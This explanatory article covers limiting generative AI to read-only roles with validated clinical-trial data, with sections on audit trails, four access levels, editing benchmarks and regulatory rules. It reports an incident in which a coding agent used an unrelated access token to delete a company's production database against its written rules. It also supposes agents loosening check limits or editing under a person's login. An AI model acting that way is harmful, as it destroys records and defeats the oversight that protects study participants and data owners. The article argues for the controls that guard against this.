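# Using generative AI with validated research data without giving it write access

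## Validated research data and the ways a model can affect them

Validated research data are study data that have passed defined checks and that researchers rely on for analysis, together with the history of changes to them. In a clinical trial, they include each participant's laboratory results, doses and side effects. Trials commonly hold them in an electronic data capture system, the software that staff at the participating hospitals and clinics (the trial's "sites") use to enter and correct participants' data. Examples include Castor and the widely used REDCap, which a group at Vanderbilt University built in 2004. *The REDCap Consortium* (Harris, Taylor and colleagues, 2019) reports 3,207 partner institutions in 128 countries by December 2018.

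Research groups now want language models to help with these data by spotting doubtful values, drafting questions to sites, suggesting codes for diagnoses and writing analysis code. But a checked record is useful only as long as people can tell who changed what, and they cannot do that if a program can alter it unseen. Read-only assistance is one way to avoid this problem. The model can read chosen data and produce suggestions, but it has no write access, which is the technical ability to create, change or delete something in the authoritative record. The authoritative record is the one stored copy that counts as the study's data, as opposed to replicas, exports and drafts. A named person accepts or rejects each suggestion, and any change then goes through a route that the model does not control.

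### One potassium result, from clinic to analysis

Suppose a trial participant gives blood at a scheduled visit and the hospital laboratory measures a potassium of 4.8 millimoles per litre. The laboratory's report is the source record, the original from which later copies are made. Under the European Medicines Agency's *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2026), the European text of the international standard for trials of medicines, source records should be attributable, legible, contemporaneous, original, accurate and complete. The laboratory has its own quality control, but no data manager has looked at the number yet. Later checks can show that the database matches the report, but they can't show that the report reflects the potassium in the participant's blood. If red cells burst in the tube and leaked potassium, even a perfect copy of the report would be misleading.

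How the 4.8 reaches the database depends on the laboratory. A central laboratory, which serves many sites, usually sends electronic files. Local laboratories typically cannot, so site staff type the results into the case report form, the trial's form for each participant. *Laboratory Data Handling* (2024) describes this step as time-consuming and error-prone. The number also needs a unit, a collection date and that laboratory's reference range. Abadie explains in *Laboratory Reference Ranges* that ranges differ with the population that supplied the healthy samples and with the method or instrument.

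In *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research*, Garza, Williams and colleagues (2023) pooled 84 papers from 1978 to 2008 to estimate how often copying data introduces errors. About 0.29% of fields were wrong when one person typed the data in once, and 0.14% when two people typed the same data independently. Medical record abstraction, where someone searches a patient's chart for the right value and copies it out, had an error rate of 6.57%. The studies are old and counted errors in different ways, so the ordering is more trustworthy than the exact rates, but finding the right value seems to go wrong far more often than typing it.

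Suppose the site's coordinator swaps the digits of 4.8 and types 8.4. An automatic check compares the entry with limits the study team set in advance, perhaps 2.5 to 6.5 for potassium. Other checks look for missing values or dates in an impossible order. In the trial behind *A multi-centered trial investigating gestational treatment with ursodeoxycholic acid compared to metformin*, these checks run whenever a user saves a page. A value that breaks a rule there automatically opens a query, which is a recorded question about that value. The coordinator then looks at the laboratory report and corrects the entry.

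A value that passes such a check is "validated" only in the sense that it is plausible. If the coordinator had typed 4.3, no range check would have caught the error. Catching it requires source data verification, in which a monitor, usually working for the trial's sponsor, compares the entry with the laboratory report. After that step, "validated" means that the entry matches the source, but only for the fields the monitor compared, which may be a minority. In the trial that *Systematic data capture reduces the need for source data verification* analyses, reviewers verified 23% of the forms after the treatment arms had closed and found errors in 1,234 of 340,532 fields, or 0.36%.

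Next the site's principal investigator signs for the data. If anyone changes a value afterwards, the investigator has to sign again, and in many systems the change also cancels the earlier source verification. *Data Entry Processes* (2024), a chapter in the Society for Clinical Data Management's practice guide, states that "data that is clean today may not be clean tomorrow". The wording dates from 2009, but the point still holds. Validation applies to a value at the time it was checked, and any later edit means the value needs to be checked again.

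Database lock is meant to stop the edits. *Database Closure* (2024), from the same guide, distinguishes three kinds:

- An interim lock takes a snapshot, a fixed copy of the data as they stood at one moment, while the study goes on.
- A soft lock limits access while data managers confirm that the data are fit for the final analysis.
- A final lock removes everyone's ability to edit.

Before the final database lock, the team resolves all queries, finishes the medical coding, reconciles outside data such as laboratory files, and audits a sample to calculate an error rate. In the trial of the drug pynegabine reported in *A randomized, double‐blind, placebo‐controlled, dose‐escalating phase IIa trial to evaluate the safety*, the data administrator locks the database only after the lead researcher, the sponsor, the statistical analyst and the data manager have all signed.

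According to *Database Closure*, most large clinical databases still contain some errors when they are locked, and a team should unlock only for errors in safety or efficacy data that could affect the conclusions. The team can log other errors, with the reason for leaving them alone. So at lock, "validated" means that the planned checks are complete, named people have approved the result, and nobody can change it without a documented unlocking.

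The statistician usually works from an analysis dataset, which code derives from the locked tables. The code converts units, calculates each participant's change from the first visit, applies the study's rules about whom to include, and may mark everyone whose potassium ever rose above 5.5. Here "validated" means that someone can trace a figure in the results back through the code to the 4.8 in the database, and from there to the laboratory report. A tuberculosis study, *The Global Consortium for Drug-resistant Tuberculosis Diagnostics (GCDD)*, shows a simple way to keep that trail. Its data manager wrote each documented correction into a database script, which applied the corrections to a new copy of the table. The raw data stayed unchanged, and the analysts used only the corrected copies.

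### Validated data and validated software

A "validated system" is different from validated data. Validating software means establishing and documenting that it consistently meets its specified requirements, such as storing what the user typed, running the checks as written and recording each change. The study's own settings, including its automatic checks and calculations, also need validating. This is a lot of work for a university, so institutions that use REDCap share it through a joint programme. *Consortium-driven rapid software validation for Research Electronic Data Capture (REDCap)* (Baker, Bosler and colleagues, 2025) describes the programme.

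Validating software does not show that the data in it are correct. Validated software will store a wrong potassium value unchanged. A spreadsheet that nobody has validated may hold only correct values, though its owner would struggle to prove it. A group also cannot rely on the validation of its data capture system to cover a language model connected to it, because the earlier testing did not include the model. Under the European Medicines Agency's text, the interfaces between systems need validation too.

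### The data query

While the database held 8.4, a data manager reading through the participant's potassium results would see 4.6, 4.9 and then 8.4, and could guess what happened. The data manager still would not change the number, because the site controls its data and must either correct the value or explain why it is acceptable. This rule matters because 8.4 might be true. A participant whose kidneys are failing can have a potassium that high, and in that case it may be the most important number in the file. The person who can check the value against the laboratory report is at the site.

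The wording of the query also matters, because a busy coordinator may just answer yes to "Should this be 4.8?" According to *Data Entry Processes*, cleaning procedures should not lead the response, because leading questions can bias a study's results. A better query states that 8.4 is outside the expected range and asks the site to check it against the source, then correct or confirm it. When the coordinator corrects the value, the audit trail, a protected log of changes, records the user's name, the date and time, the old and new values, and the reason.

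Software can enforce this division of labour. In the University of Alberta's *Study Monitoring* guide for REDCap, the monitor has a role that can read but not edit the forms. The monitor opens a query, the coordinator responds, and the monitor reviews the response and closes the query. The monitor locks the form once all queries are closed. In the trial *Delayed cold-stored vs. room temperature stored platelet transfusions*, only investigators and other authorised site staff may correct a discrepancy, whoever found it.

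Clinical trials separated suggesting a change from accepting it long before language models existed. One party reads the data and raises a doubt, and another has the authority to act on it. However, a well-written query leaves out the answer, while a model asked to find errors will often supply one ("8.4 is probably 4.8"), which makes its suggestion a leading question by default.

The guide makes an exception for "self-evident corrections", which qualified data management staff may make without asking the site first. Examples are an obvious spelling mistake, a conversion where the unit is stated, or a missing identifier whose true value is plain. The site must hold a copy of the rules that permit such corrections, and the audit trail must show the changes. Anyone who wants to let a model edit data will probably start with this exception. But someone still has to judge which corrections are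 self-evident, because swapped digits in a potassium result can also look like an obvious mistake.

Checking and correcting research data takes a lot of labour, which explains much of the interest in models. *Data quality in an HIV vaccine efficacy clinical trial in South Africa* reports 37,741 queries on 781,460 form pages from 14 sites. The sites answered three-quarters of the queries within seven days. *Evaluation of Data Errors and Monitoring Activities in a Trial in Japan* reports about 22 corrections per participant at one group of sites and 24 at another, counting changes to both the forms and the source data.

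### Language models, tool calls and agents

A language model is a program that takes in text and continues it by repeatedly estimating which fragments are likely to come next and adding one of them. It cannot open a database on its own, so developers connect it to tools. A tool call is model output in an agreed format that the surrounding software treats as a request to run a function, such as fetching a participant's potassium results. The software runs the function and passes the result back to the model as text. An agent is a model that makes a series of these calls, using each result to choose the next step, until it finishes the task or reaches a limit.

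What an agent can do to a record depends on its tools and their credentials, the passwords, keys or tokens that give a program certain permissions on a system. An instruction not to edit anything is only text for the model to process and doesn't change those permissions. If the tools can only read, the model can't change the record through them, whatever it outputs.

The same question can also produce different answers on different runs. Software often picks the next fragment partly at random, using the model's estimated probabilities, and one different fragment early on can change everything after it. Always taking the most likely fragment removes most of this variation, but small differences in how the hardware adds numbers can still change the result when two fragments are almost equally likely. Providers also replace their models occasionally, which can change the answers. A model may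 suggest changing 8.4 to 4.8 on Monday and suggest no change on Tuesday, whereas a range check with fixed limits treats 8.4 the same way every time, so a team can test it once and rely on it until someone changes the rule. A group that wants a record of what its staff saw therefore has to store the model's suggestions, because asking again may not reproduce them.

### Four levels of access

It helps to sort the uses of a model by how its output gets into the authoritative record, if it gets there at all.

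1. **The output is only read.** A data manager asks the model which potassium results look odd and reads the answer. None of the model's text enters the record.
2. **A person retypes or copies it.** The model suggests 4.8. The coordinator checks the laboratory report and types 4.8 into the form.
3. **The system writes it when a person accepts.** The suggestion waits in a staging area, a store separate from the record. The coordinator presses "accept", and a process with its own credential makes the change and logs it.
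4. **The model writes directly.** An agent with an editing tool changes 8.4 to 4.8 itself.

Read-only assistance covers levels 1 to 3. The levels describe ways a model can affect the data, not products, so the same chat program can be used at level 1 and level 2 at different times. The level depends on how the arrangement works in practice. If an agent can press "accept" itself, the arrangement is at level 4, whatever its designers call it.

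At levels 2 and 3, the model's output still ends up in the data. Suppose this time that 8.4 was the true result, from a participant with failing kidneys. The model suggests 4.8 because the earlier values were normal, and the coordinator accepts without opening the laboratory report. The record now shows a normal potassium instead of a dangerous one, and the audit trail is complete, with a name, a time, both values and a reason. This failure is realistic because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking. Restricting write access settles who has the authority to change the data and gives a person a chance to catch the mistake, but it doesn't ensure that the data are correct.

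Lower levels have some risks that higher ones avoid. Retyping values at level 2 can introduce typing errors, and the audit trail will normally show only the coordinator, not that a model proposed the value. Level 3 avoids the retyping and can link the change to the stored suggestion, but it makes accepting a suggestion quicker than checking it. Even level 1 can affect the data, although the model never changes the record. If the model's list of odd results leaves out a wrong one and the data manager checks only what is on the list, the error stays in the record.

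## Deciding which records the model must not change

The right level for a record depends partly on how well models edit. A team that keeps every record at level 1, where people only read the model's output, gives up much of the help a model can offer, while a team that allows level 4 everywhere has to trust the model to edit without mistakes. Three researchers at Microsoft tested how well models edit in a study in April 2026.

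### What repeated editing does to a document

Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, had 19 language models edit real documents 20 times in a row. Their test, DELEGATE-52, covers 52 professional fields, including accounting, crystallography and music notation. Scoring such edits normally requires a correct answer for each one, so experts would have had to write thousands. The researchers instead chose edits that can be exactly reversed. In one example, the model splits a non-profit's ledger into files by type of expense. In a new session, with no memory of the previous one, it merges the files back into a single ledger in date order. A perfect model would return the original ledger, so any difference is damage the model introduced.

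To measure the damage, the researchers wrote a program for each field that extracts a document's contents and scores how closely two versions match. In a recipe, for instance, the ingredients count for 40% of the score, the steps for 40% and the tips for 20%. Changing 200 grams of butter to 800 lowers the score, but rewriting 200 grams as 0.2 kilograms does not. Each run had ten round trips, or 20 edits, and each edit started from the previous edit's output.

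The average scores for six of the models were as follows, where 100 means that nothing changed:

| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 |
| GPT 5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 |
| GPT 4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 |

The best models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4, still lost about 25% of the content on average, compared with 50% across all 19 models. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 were almost level after two edits but 16 points apart after 20, so a quick trial is a poor guide to how a model will do over a long job.

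Laban and colleagues call a model ready for a field if it still scores at least 98% after 20 edits. Gemini 3.1 Pro met that standard in 11 of the 52 fields. Python code was the only field that most models, 17 of the 19, preserved almost perfectly.

Damage in individual runs came mostly in sudden drops, although the averages suggest a gradual decline. A model would go several rounds with hardly any damage and then lose 10 to 30 points or more in a single round trip. Drops of at least 10 points accounted for about 80% of the damage. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, such a drop had occurred in 6.5% of runs after two edits and in 38.1% after 20. Someone who checked the first couple of edits closely would usually have seen nothing alarming and might well have stopped checking.

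The kind of damage also matters for research data. Weaker models mostly dropped content, which a row count would reveal, but the strongest models mostly kept the right number of items and got some of them wrong. Laban and colleagues found that GPT 5.2 did worse at reorganising a whole document, by splitting, merging or classifying its contents, than at making local changes to the text. Merging laboratory files and coding diagnoses are both the harder kind of task.

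Four GPT models did worse when the researchers gave them basic tools for reading files, writing files and running code. After 20 edits, they scored an average of 6 points lower than they had without the tools. They had more text to process, and although they could have used search-and-replace to avoid writing out the whole document again, they still wrote out files themselves more often than they changed them with code. Scores were also lower on longer documents. After 20 edits, GPT 5.4 scored 91.4 on documents of about 1,000 tokens (the text fragments that models process) and 59.9 on documents of about 10,000 tokens. A trial's database is far larger than 10,000 tokens.

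Each program weights the parts of a document differently, so a score of 75 doesn't mean that a quarter of the values are wrong. The score covers a pair of edits, so it can't show whether the splitting or the merging caused the damage. It also measures whether the content survived, not whether the edit was good. In about one in six steps, the model carried out only part of the instruction, which probably inflated the scores.

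Nobody checked the work between edits, either. Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* (May 2026) describes DELEGATE-52 as a stress test and points out that commercial systems can reduce the damage with checking steps and specialised tools. Microsoft sells such systems, but the point is fair, and it also supports checking the model's edits before they reach the record.

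### Later models

Newer models have since replaced all 19, and nobody appears to have published DELEGATE-52 results for the replacements. The closest evidence comes from tests of office documents.

In *DocOps*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested models on 210 tasks involving spreadsheets, presentations, Word files and PDFs. They used programs to check that the model had made the requested change and had left specified other parts alone. The best combination, GPT-5.5 working through OpenAI's coding agent Codex, passed 67% of the tasks. Success fell almost to zero on long spreadsheet tasks. One common failure was what they call destructive editing, where a model breaks formulas or flattens a structured table into plain text. GPT-5.5 passed only 14% of the tasks when it used a fixed set of document functions instead of Codex, so the poor result for tools in DELEGATE-52 may reflect the basic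 tools that Laban and colleagues supplied.

By November the best result was much higher. *WordEval* (Park, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 642 Word edits, such as inserting a chart and then labelling it. Claude Code with Opus 5 passed 87.1%, against an average of 82.8% for three human participants. The seven other systems passed between 44.5% and 66.7%. This is good evidence that one current system can make a requested edit about as reliably as a person. However, each case starts from a fresh document, so the test doesn't show what happens when errors build up over 20 edits. A 13% failure rate would also be too high for a study's data.

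### Silent damage and sudden loss

A model with write access can also delete an entire database at once. On 25 April 2026, a coding agent took nine seconds to delete the live database of PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental firms. In *5 Lessons from the 9-Second AI Agent That Deleted a Production Database*, Balinov reconstructs the event from the founder's public account. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, searched the company's code and found an access token in a file unrelated to its task. The token was created for managing web domains, but it also carried permission to delete production data. The agent deleted the database even though the founder's written rules for it prohibited destructive commands.

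The hosting company kept the backups in the same storage volume as the database, so they disappeared with it. PocketOS fell back on a three-month-old copy, and its founder spent the weekend rebuilding bookings from payment records and confirmation emails. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents.

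This loss was terrible, but impossible to miss. A recent backup stored somewhere else, out of reach of the same token, would have limited it to whatever customers had entered since the last copy. Backups help much less with damage that goes unnoticed.

A hypothetical trial of a blood pressure drug that can raise potassium has 400 participants at ten hospitals. Each participant makes six visits, with 80 values recorded per visit, for a total of 192,000 values. While tidying the laboratory table, an agent with an editing tool changes ten potassium results by a few tenths, such as from 4.8 to 4.3, and all ten pass the range check. Danjou's *The hidden corruption tax of AI delegation* gives a more alarming example of the same problem, in which a dose changes from 5 mg to 50 mg and still passes every automatic check on the code that contains it.

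Backups can repair the damage only if somebody notices it while a good copy still exists. That night's backup copies the ten wrong values, and so does every backup after it. If the team keeps backups for 90 days, none of them contains the right values by July. Suppose the statistician notices something odd in October, and a copy from February happens to survive. Restoring it would also erase more than seven months of legitimate entries and corrections, so someone would have to compare the two versions value by value.

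An ordinary quality audit probably wouldn't find the problem either. At the 0.29% error rate that Garza and colleagues found for one person typing, the database would already contain about 560 wrong values, and ten more would barely change the total. An audit of a random tenth of the values would have about a 65% chance of including at least one of those ten, but the auditor would probably mistake it for a typing error and correct only that value.

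An exact comparison with a snapshot taken when the data were known to be good does find silent damage. After database lock this is easy, because nothing should differ. While the study is running, hundreds of values change for good reasons, so each difference has to match an approved change. The audit trail makes that check possible as long as the edit went through the data capture system. If an agent edits an exported file, or the database tables underneath the system, there may be no audit trail entry to match.

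Asking a second model whether the two versions agree is a poor substitute. Laban and colleagues had GPT 5.4 rate the similarity of documents before and after editing. On the harder cases, its ratings explained less than a quarter of the variation in scores from their field-specific programs. Documents with serious errors often got high ratings because they looked similar to the originals.

### Current practice

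Some researchers already let models prepare the data they analyse. Adıyeke and Mendes (2026), in *Safety and Analgesic Consumption Impact of Continuous Peripheral Regional Analgesia*, studied 181 hospital stays after the 2023 earthquake in Türkiye. They disclose that they used two Claude models to consolidate, clean and cross-match four hospital sources (drug orders, laboratory results, transfusions and the surgical log) into the dataset they analysed. They also used the models to write and run the analysis code. They report reviewing and verifying all the links and outputs, but don't explain how in the disclosure.

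There is no sign that their dataset is wrong. But cross-matching is a form of merging, and the main kidney analysis rests on only 29 cases of kidney injury, so matching a few creatinine results to the wrong patients could have changed the finding. A wrongly matched row looks just like any other row. However, the authors built the dataset from extracts, so someone could rebuild it and compare as long as the hospital's own records stayed unchanged. A mistake in those records would have been much harder to correct.

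### Rating each record

That is the main reason to choose a level for each record instead of one for the whole study. The team first lists everything that the results rest on. The database is the obvious entry, but the list should also include the wording of forms and their translations, the limits in the automatic checks, the analysis code, the audit trail and the backups. Then, for each item, it can ask:

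- **Would anyone notice a wrong change, and how soon?** A missing table stops work the same day. A plausible wrong number may never attract attention.
- **What would it take to undo?** This includes anything people had already done because of the error. Restoring a file takes minutes, but nobody can take back a dose.
- **What depends on it?** An error in one participant's potassium affects one participant. An error in the line of code that converts potassium units affects everyone whose hospital reports in those units.

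The answers point to the highest permitted level, and any lower level is also fine. Level 1 suits records that nobody should edit in routine work, such as the audit trail. Level 2 suits records where errors are hard to see or have lasting effects, because a person has to make each change by hand and can work from the original source. Level 3 suits records where the reviewer can see everything needed for a decision next to the suggestion and can reverse the decision later. Level 4 is acceptable for working copies that the team could throw away.

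The choice between levels 2 and 3 is the least clear. Level 3 might be safer if the "accept" button required the reviewer to open the laboratory report first, since it avoids the retyping. The ratings are only a starting point, and regulators' rules for research records can require a stricter level than the ratings suggest.

For the invented blood pressure trial, the result might look like this:

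| Record | Would anyone notice an error? | Can the team undo it? | What depends on it? | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source records, such as laboratory reports | Rarely; there is no earlier record to compare | Only if the laboratory kept another copy | Everything below | 1 |
| Entered values, such as potassium | Only if implausible, or if a monitor compares it with the source | Yes, unless a doctor has already acted on it | Participants' safety and the main result | 2 |
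| Codes for side effects | Usually; the site's own words stand next to the code | Yes, until a safety report has gone out | Tables of side effects | 3 |
| Form wording and translations | Only someone who reads both languages | Not after participants have answered | Every answer to that question | 2 before first use, then 1 |
| Limits in automatic checks | Rarely; a check that is too loose raises no alarm | Yes, by rerunning it, though late queries are harder to answer | Every value entered in the meantime | 2 |
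| Locked dataset | Yes, if someone compares it with the snapshot | Yes, from the snapshot | The published results | 1 |
| Analysis dataset | Yes, when someone rebuilds it | Yes, by rebuilding it | Every table in the paper | 1 |
| Approved analysis code | The changed lines are easy to see, their effect less so | Yes, until publication | Every table in the paper | 3 |
| Audit trail | Rarely; it is what people would check | No | Tracing any other change | 1 |
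| Backups | Not until someone needs one | No | Recovery from sudden loss | 1 |
| Scratch copies of code or data | Perhaps not | Yes, by copying again | Nothing, if nobody reports results from them | 4 |

Entered values get level 2 mainly because people act on them. Suppose the trial's doctors stop the drug when potassium goes above 6.0. If a participant's true result is 6.4 but the record shows 4.6, the participant may keep taking a drug that has become dangerous. The team can correct the number in seconds once someone finds the error, but by then the participant may have had weeks of extra doses. The coordinator should therefore look at the laboratory report before typing anything, whatever the model suggests.

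A bad change to a translated form can do lasting damage, even though the old text is easy to restore. Suppose the English form asks about dizziness "in the past 24 hours" and a model revises the Portuguese form to ask about "the past few days". Participants at the Portuguese-speaking hospitals will report more dizziness, and each answer will look normal. Restoring the old wording doesn't fix the answers already collected, because those participants answered a different question. Before the form goes into use, a translator can review the model's suggestions and enter the ones that hold up. After that, any change requires a new version of the form, and the team needs to know which participants saw which version.

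The analysis dataset is a poor candidate for level 4, even though errors in it are visible and easy to undo. The code is supposed to produce that dataset, so nobody, human or model, has a reason to edit it by hand. A manual correction would vanish the next time someone ran the code, or survive unexplained in a copy used for a table. If the model detects a problem in the dataset, the useful response is to suggest a change to the code or flag the underlying value for checking.

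The limits in the automatic checks matter because they protect other records. An agent with permission to adjust them could raise the upper limit for potassium from 6.5 to 8.5 to reduce false alarms. A typing error of 8.4 would then pass without a query, so the data would get worse even though the agent had changed none of it.

Backups and the audit trail are at level 1, though the model may not need to read them. A log of whether each backup succeeded is enough for it to warn about failures. There are other records the model should not be able to read, and that decision is separate from the four levels. The clearest case is the list of who received the drug and who received the placebo, because a model that could read it might reveal the treatment to staff who aren't supposed to know.

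Levels also change during the study. A potassium value is at level 2 while the sites are entering data and at level 1 after the lock. Scratch copies are harmless only while they remain separate from the approved versions. If an agent can edit a scratch copy of the code and also replace the approved version with it, the approved code is at level 4, regardless of the level listed in the table. The permissions on the model's credentials must enforce the decisions recorded in the table.

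### Would better models make the restriction unnecessary?

Models are improving quickly, so such a table might be out of date within a year. In DELEGATE-52, the scores of OpenAI's models rose from 14.7% with GPT 4o to 71.5% with GPT 5.4, and the versions Laban and colleagues tested were only 16 months apart. Opus 5 beat the human participants in WordEval. The commercial test lab Signal65 reports that Claude Fable 5.1 completed 276 of 280 jobs as an agent, including all 160 that the lab classes as governed-data jobs.

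Progress is uneven, though. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* also gives scores for GDP.xlsx, a test in which models answer questions about professional spreadsheets. The top score was 38.3%, from Gemini 4 Argon. The test doesn't measure whether a model leaves the spreadsheet intact, but it is risky to let a model edit a table that it misreads.

A model would need an error rate below 0.29% to type corrections more accurately than the coordinator. The Japanese trial described earlier had about 22 corrections per participant at one group of sites, which would mean 8,800 corrections in a trial of 400 people. Even a perfect result on 160 jobs is compatible with a true failure rate of nearly 2%, and at that rate about 165 of the corrections would be wrong. This is only a rough guide, because Signal65's jobs are not data corrections. At a failure rate of 0.1%, the model would get about nine corrections wrong,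 compared with about 26 for one person typing them all at the 0.29% rate, and the restriction would be hard to defend on typing accuracy alone.

But several of the reasons for the table apply however accurate the model is. Someone at the hospital still has to check a potassium of 8.4 against the laboratory report. A single model's errors can also be more alike than those of ten coordinators. If it reads 03/04 as 3 April when one laboratory means 4 March, it may make the same mistake for every participant whose results come from that laboratory. At PocketOS, one action caused the damage, using a token that should never have permitted it. A lower error rate makes such an action rarer but doesn't reduce the loss when it happens, and people may pay less attention to an agent that rarely fails.

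Another, simpler reason for the limits on level 1 records is that they also apply to people. Even the most careful statistician in the trial can't edit the audit trail or quietly change a locked value, so a model's skill doesn't justify an exception either. Better models could change the decision for side-effect codes, routine code changes and perhaps some entered values.

A team that wants evidence for moving one of those records to a less strict level can use the method of DELEGATE-52. The team has the model edit a copy of the data in ways that can be reversed, such as splitting the table by hospital and merging it again, or converting the units and converting them back, for 20 edits or more. A short program then compares every value with the original. The test needs no answer key and doesn't put the original data at risk, because the model edits only the copy. If any values differ, the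 record stays at its present level. If all of them match, that is evidence only for that version of the model and those kinds of edit, so the team would have to repeat the test when the provider replaces the model.

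## What regulators require when research records are changed

In a drug trial, a perfect score on that test would not be enough to justify giving a model more freedom. The main rules for clinical trials also require the people running a trial to control who and what can change the data, and to keep a history of changes that an inspector can follow. None of these rules forbids giving a model write access. A draft European text would bar generative models from some work, but it covers the manufacture of medicines, not trials.

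Trials of new medicines generally follow ICH E6(R3), the international standard for good clinical practice. The principles and first annex of the European Medicines Agency (EMA) version have applied since July 2025. A second annex, which covers topics such as remote visits and data from routine care, takes effect on 15 January 2027. European inspectors add detail about software in EMA's *Guideline on computerised systems and electronic data in clinical trials* (2023).

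The US rule is 21 CFR Part 11 (Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, Part 11). Its main requirements are listed in section 11.10, *Controls for closed systems*, which is available in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal rules. A closed system is one whose owner knows all the users and controls their access, which describes most trial databases. Part 11 is binding, whereas the two European texts are guidelines. ICH E6(R3) allows sponsors to use an approach other than the one in its annexes if they can justify it and it achieves the same purpose.

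### What the history of a correction should contain

The three texts agree on most points:

| | ICH E6(R3) | EMA guideline | Section 11.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who | The person or computerised system that made the correction | Username, role and organisation | No separate item, but only authorised individuals may alter a record |
| When | An unambiguous date and time | Date and time, with the time zone | Date and time |
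| Old value | The first entry and every later change | Previous and current value, field by field | Changes must not obscure earlier information |
| Reason | Where appropriate | Where applicable | Not mentioned |
| Who may edit | Users whose duties call for it | Users with the fewest privileges their duties allow | Authorised individuals |

A model's suggestions are most likely to cause trouble in the reason recorded for a change. Under ICH E6(R3), a correction needs a justification and support from source records from around the time of the original entry. The model may have proposed 4.8 for the mistyped potassium of 8.4 because the participant's earlier results were similar. That similarity is a good reason to check the laboratory report, but it isn't a source record. The reason in the audit trail should be something like "laboratory report shows 4.8". If the "accept" button always fills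 in "AI suggestion accepted", the audit trail won't contain a justification for any of the changes.

The written requirement is looser in the United States. Section 11.10 doesn't mention reasons for changes, and in 2003 guidance the FDA, the medicines regulator, said it would interpret Part 11 narrowly. While it re-examined the rule, it did not intend to enforce several requirements, including those on validation and audit trails. A sponsor has little to gain from relying on this leniency, especially if it also wants approval in Europe. The team would also need the audit trail if a model's suggestions turned out to be wrong.

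### Whose name the audit trail should show

None of the three texts deals directly with a value that a model proposed and a person accepted, so applying them takes some interpretation. The easiest case is level 2, where the coordinator types the correction, so the audit trail should show the coordinator's name. None of the texts explicitly requires a mention of the model, but under the EMA guideline, a change that follows a warning from an automatic check should be traceable to that warning. The case for recording a language model's involvement seems at least as strong, because the model proposed the new value itself.

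At level 3, the coordinator presses "accept" and a separate process writes the value, so either could be what ICH E6(R3) calls "the person or computerised system making the correction". The record should name both. It should name the coordinator because the guideline lists attributability to an individual as one purpose of access control, and an inspector may need to ask that individual what the laboratory report showed. It should name the process because the record would otherwise hide how the value got into the database, and EMA inspectors expect to be able to tell human accounts from machine accounts.

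The safest reading is that the entry should name the coordinator as the person who made the change and identify the machine account that wrote it. The entry should also link to a stored record that identifies the model as the source of the suggestion. ICH E6(R3) supports keeping that record because it calls for systems to log workflow actions as well as edits, and accepting or rejecting a suggestion is a workflow action.

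The American text has much the same effect. The audit trail in eCFR section 11.10 covers "operator entries and actions", and the operator here is the coordinator. The organisation must also have written policies that hold people responsible for actions taken under their electronic signatures, so a coordinator who signs for a wrong value can't pass the responsibility to the model.

If the model writes directly (level 4), the audit trail should attribute its changes to the model's own machine account, never to a person who didn't make them. Misattribution can easily happen by accident when an agent works in a browser where the coordinator is already logged in, because the data capture system will record all the agent's edits under the coordinator's name, even those the coordinator never saw. The EMA guideline treats shared accounts as a violation of data integrity, and an agent using someone's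 login is sharing that person's account.

### Who may accept, and how

The EMA guideline also limits who can accept a change. The sponsor should not change data that the investigator or a participant entered, manually or automatically, unless the investigator authorises it. For potassium results that site staff typed in, the "accept" button should therefore be available to the site, not to the sponsor's data managers.

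The guideline leaves open whether the investigator must authorise each change or can approve a class of changes in advance. Data managers already have advance approval to make self-evident corrections under rules that the site holds. A similar rule for a model might be defensible if it is as narrow as "convert glucose from milligrams per decilitre when the form states that unit". A rule such as "correct likely typing errors" would be much harder to defend, because the investigator would be approving changes without knowing what they were.

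Under another provision, form fields should not be prefilled unless they are read-only and the system calculates them from data already entered, as with body surface area. The provision covers data collection and doesn't mention corrections, but an inspector could still object if a team prefills a suggested correction, such as 4.8, for the coordinator to save. It is safer to show the suggestion next to the field.

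Under the same guideline, an electronic signature must identify the signer, record the time and have an unbreakable link to what the person signed, so that any later change makes the signature visibly invalid. If the site accepts 40 suggestions after the investigator has signed, the investigator must review 40 changes before signing again, so it makes sense to run the model before the planned sign-offs. The guideline also says that one signature just before database lock will rarely be enough, and that signing in batches undermines thorough review. An "accept all" button for the model's suggestions would also undermine it.

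### How close the trial rules come to requiring read-only access

A team could, in principle, let a model correct trial data directly and still comply. ICH E6(R3) allows corrections by a computerised system, and the EMA guideline allows automatic changes that the investigator has authorised. The team would have to give the model its own account, keep the full history and have a source record behind every correction. It would also have to validate the arrangement and, under ICH E6(R3), assess every later change to the system, which is hard if the provider can replace the model without notice.

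The least-privilege rule in the EMA guideline comes closer to requiring read-only access. Under this rule, users should have only the access rights they need for their duties, and only for as long as they need them. A model used only to suggest corrections should therefore not have write access. If the team decides that the model should also make corrections, the rule does not prohibit write access, but the team must justify it.

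A model that reviews trial data clearly should not have administrator rights. Someone with these rights can often switch off the audit trail, or change the database tables underneath the data capture system without leaving an entry. Under ICH E6(R3), people with such rights should be independent of the trial and take no part in generating, modifying or reviewing its data. A model that looks for doubtful potassium values is reviewing data, so it should not also hold a database administrator's credential. The guideline also states that nobody should disable the audit trail, and that people should edit it only in rare cases and for a documented reason, such as removing personal information that someone entered by mistake.

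These requirements apply to AI even though they hardly mention it. The EMA guideline covers AI used for medical coding, data clarification and queries, and leaves any further requirements for AI to a possible future annex.

### The proposed ban in medicine manufacturing

Draft Annex 22 to the EU's good manufacturing practice (GMP) rules for medicines comes closest to a ban. The European Commission's *Stakeholders’ Consultation on EudraLex Volume 4* presented it in July 2025 with a revision of Annex 11, which covers computerised systems in manufacturing. According to GMP Publishing, the revision strengthens the requirements for audit trails, electronic signatures and security. Neither annex applies to clinical trial data.

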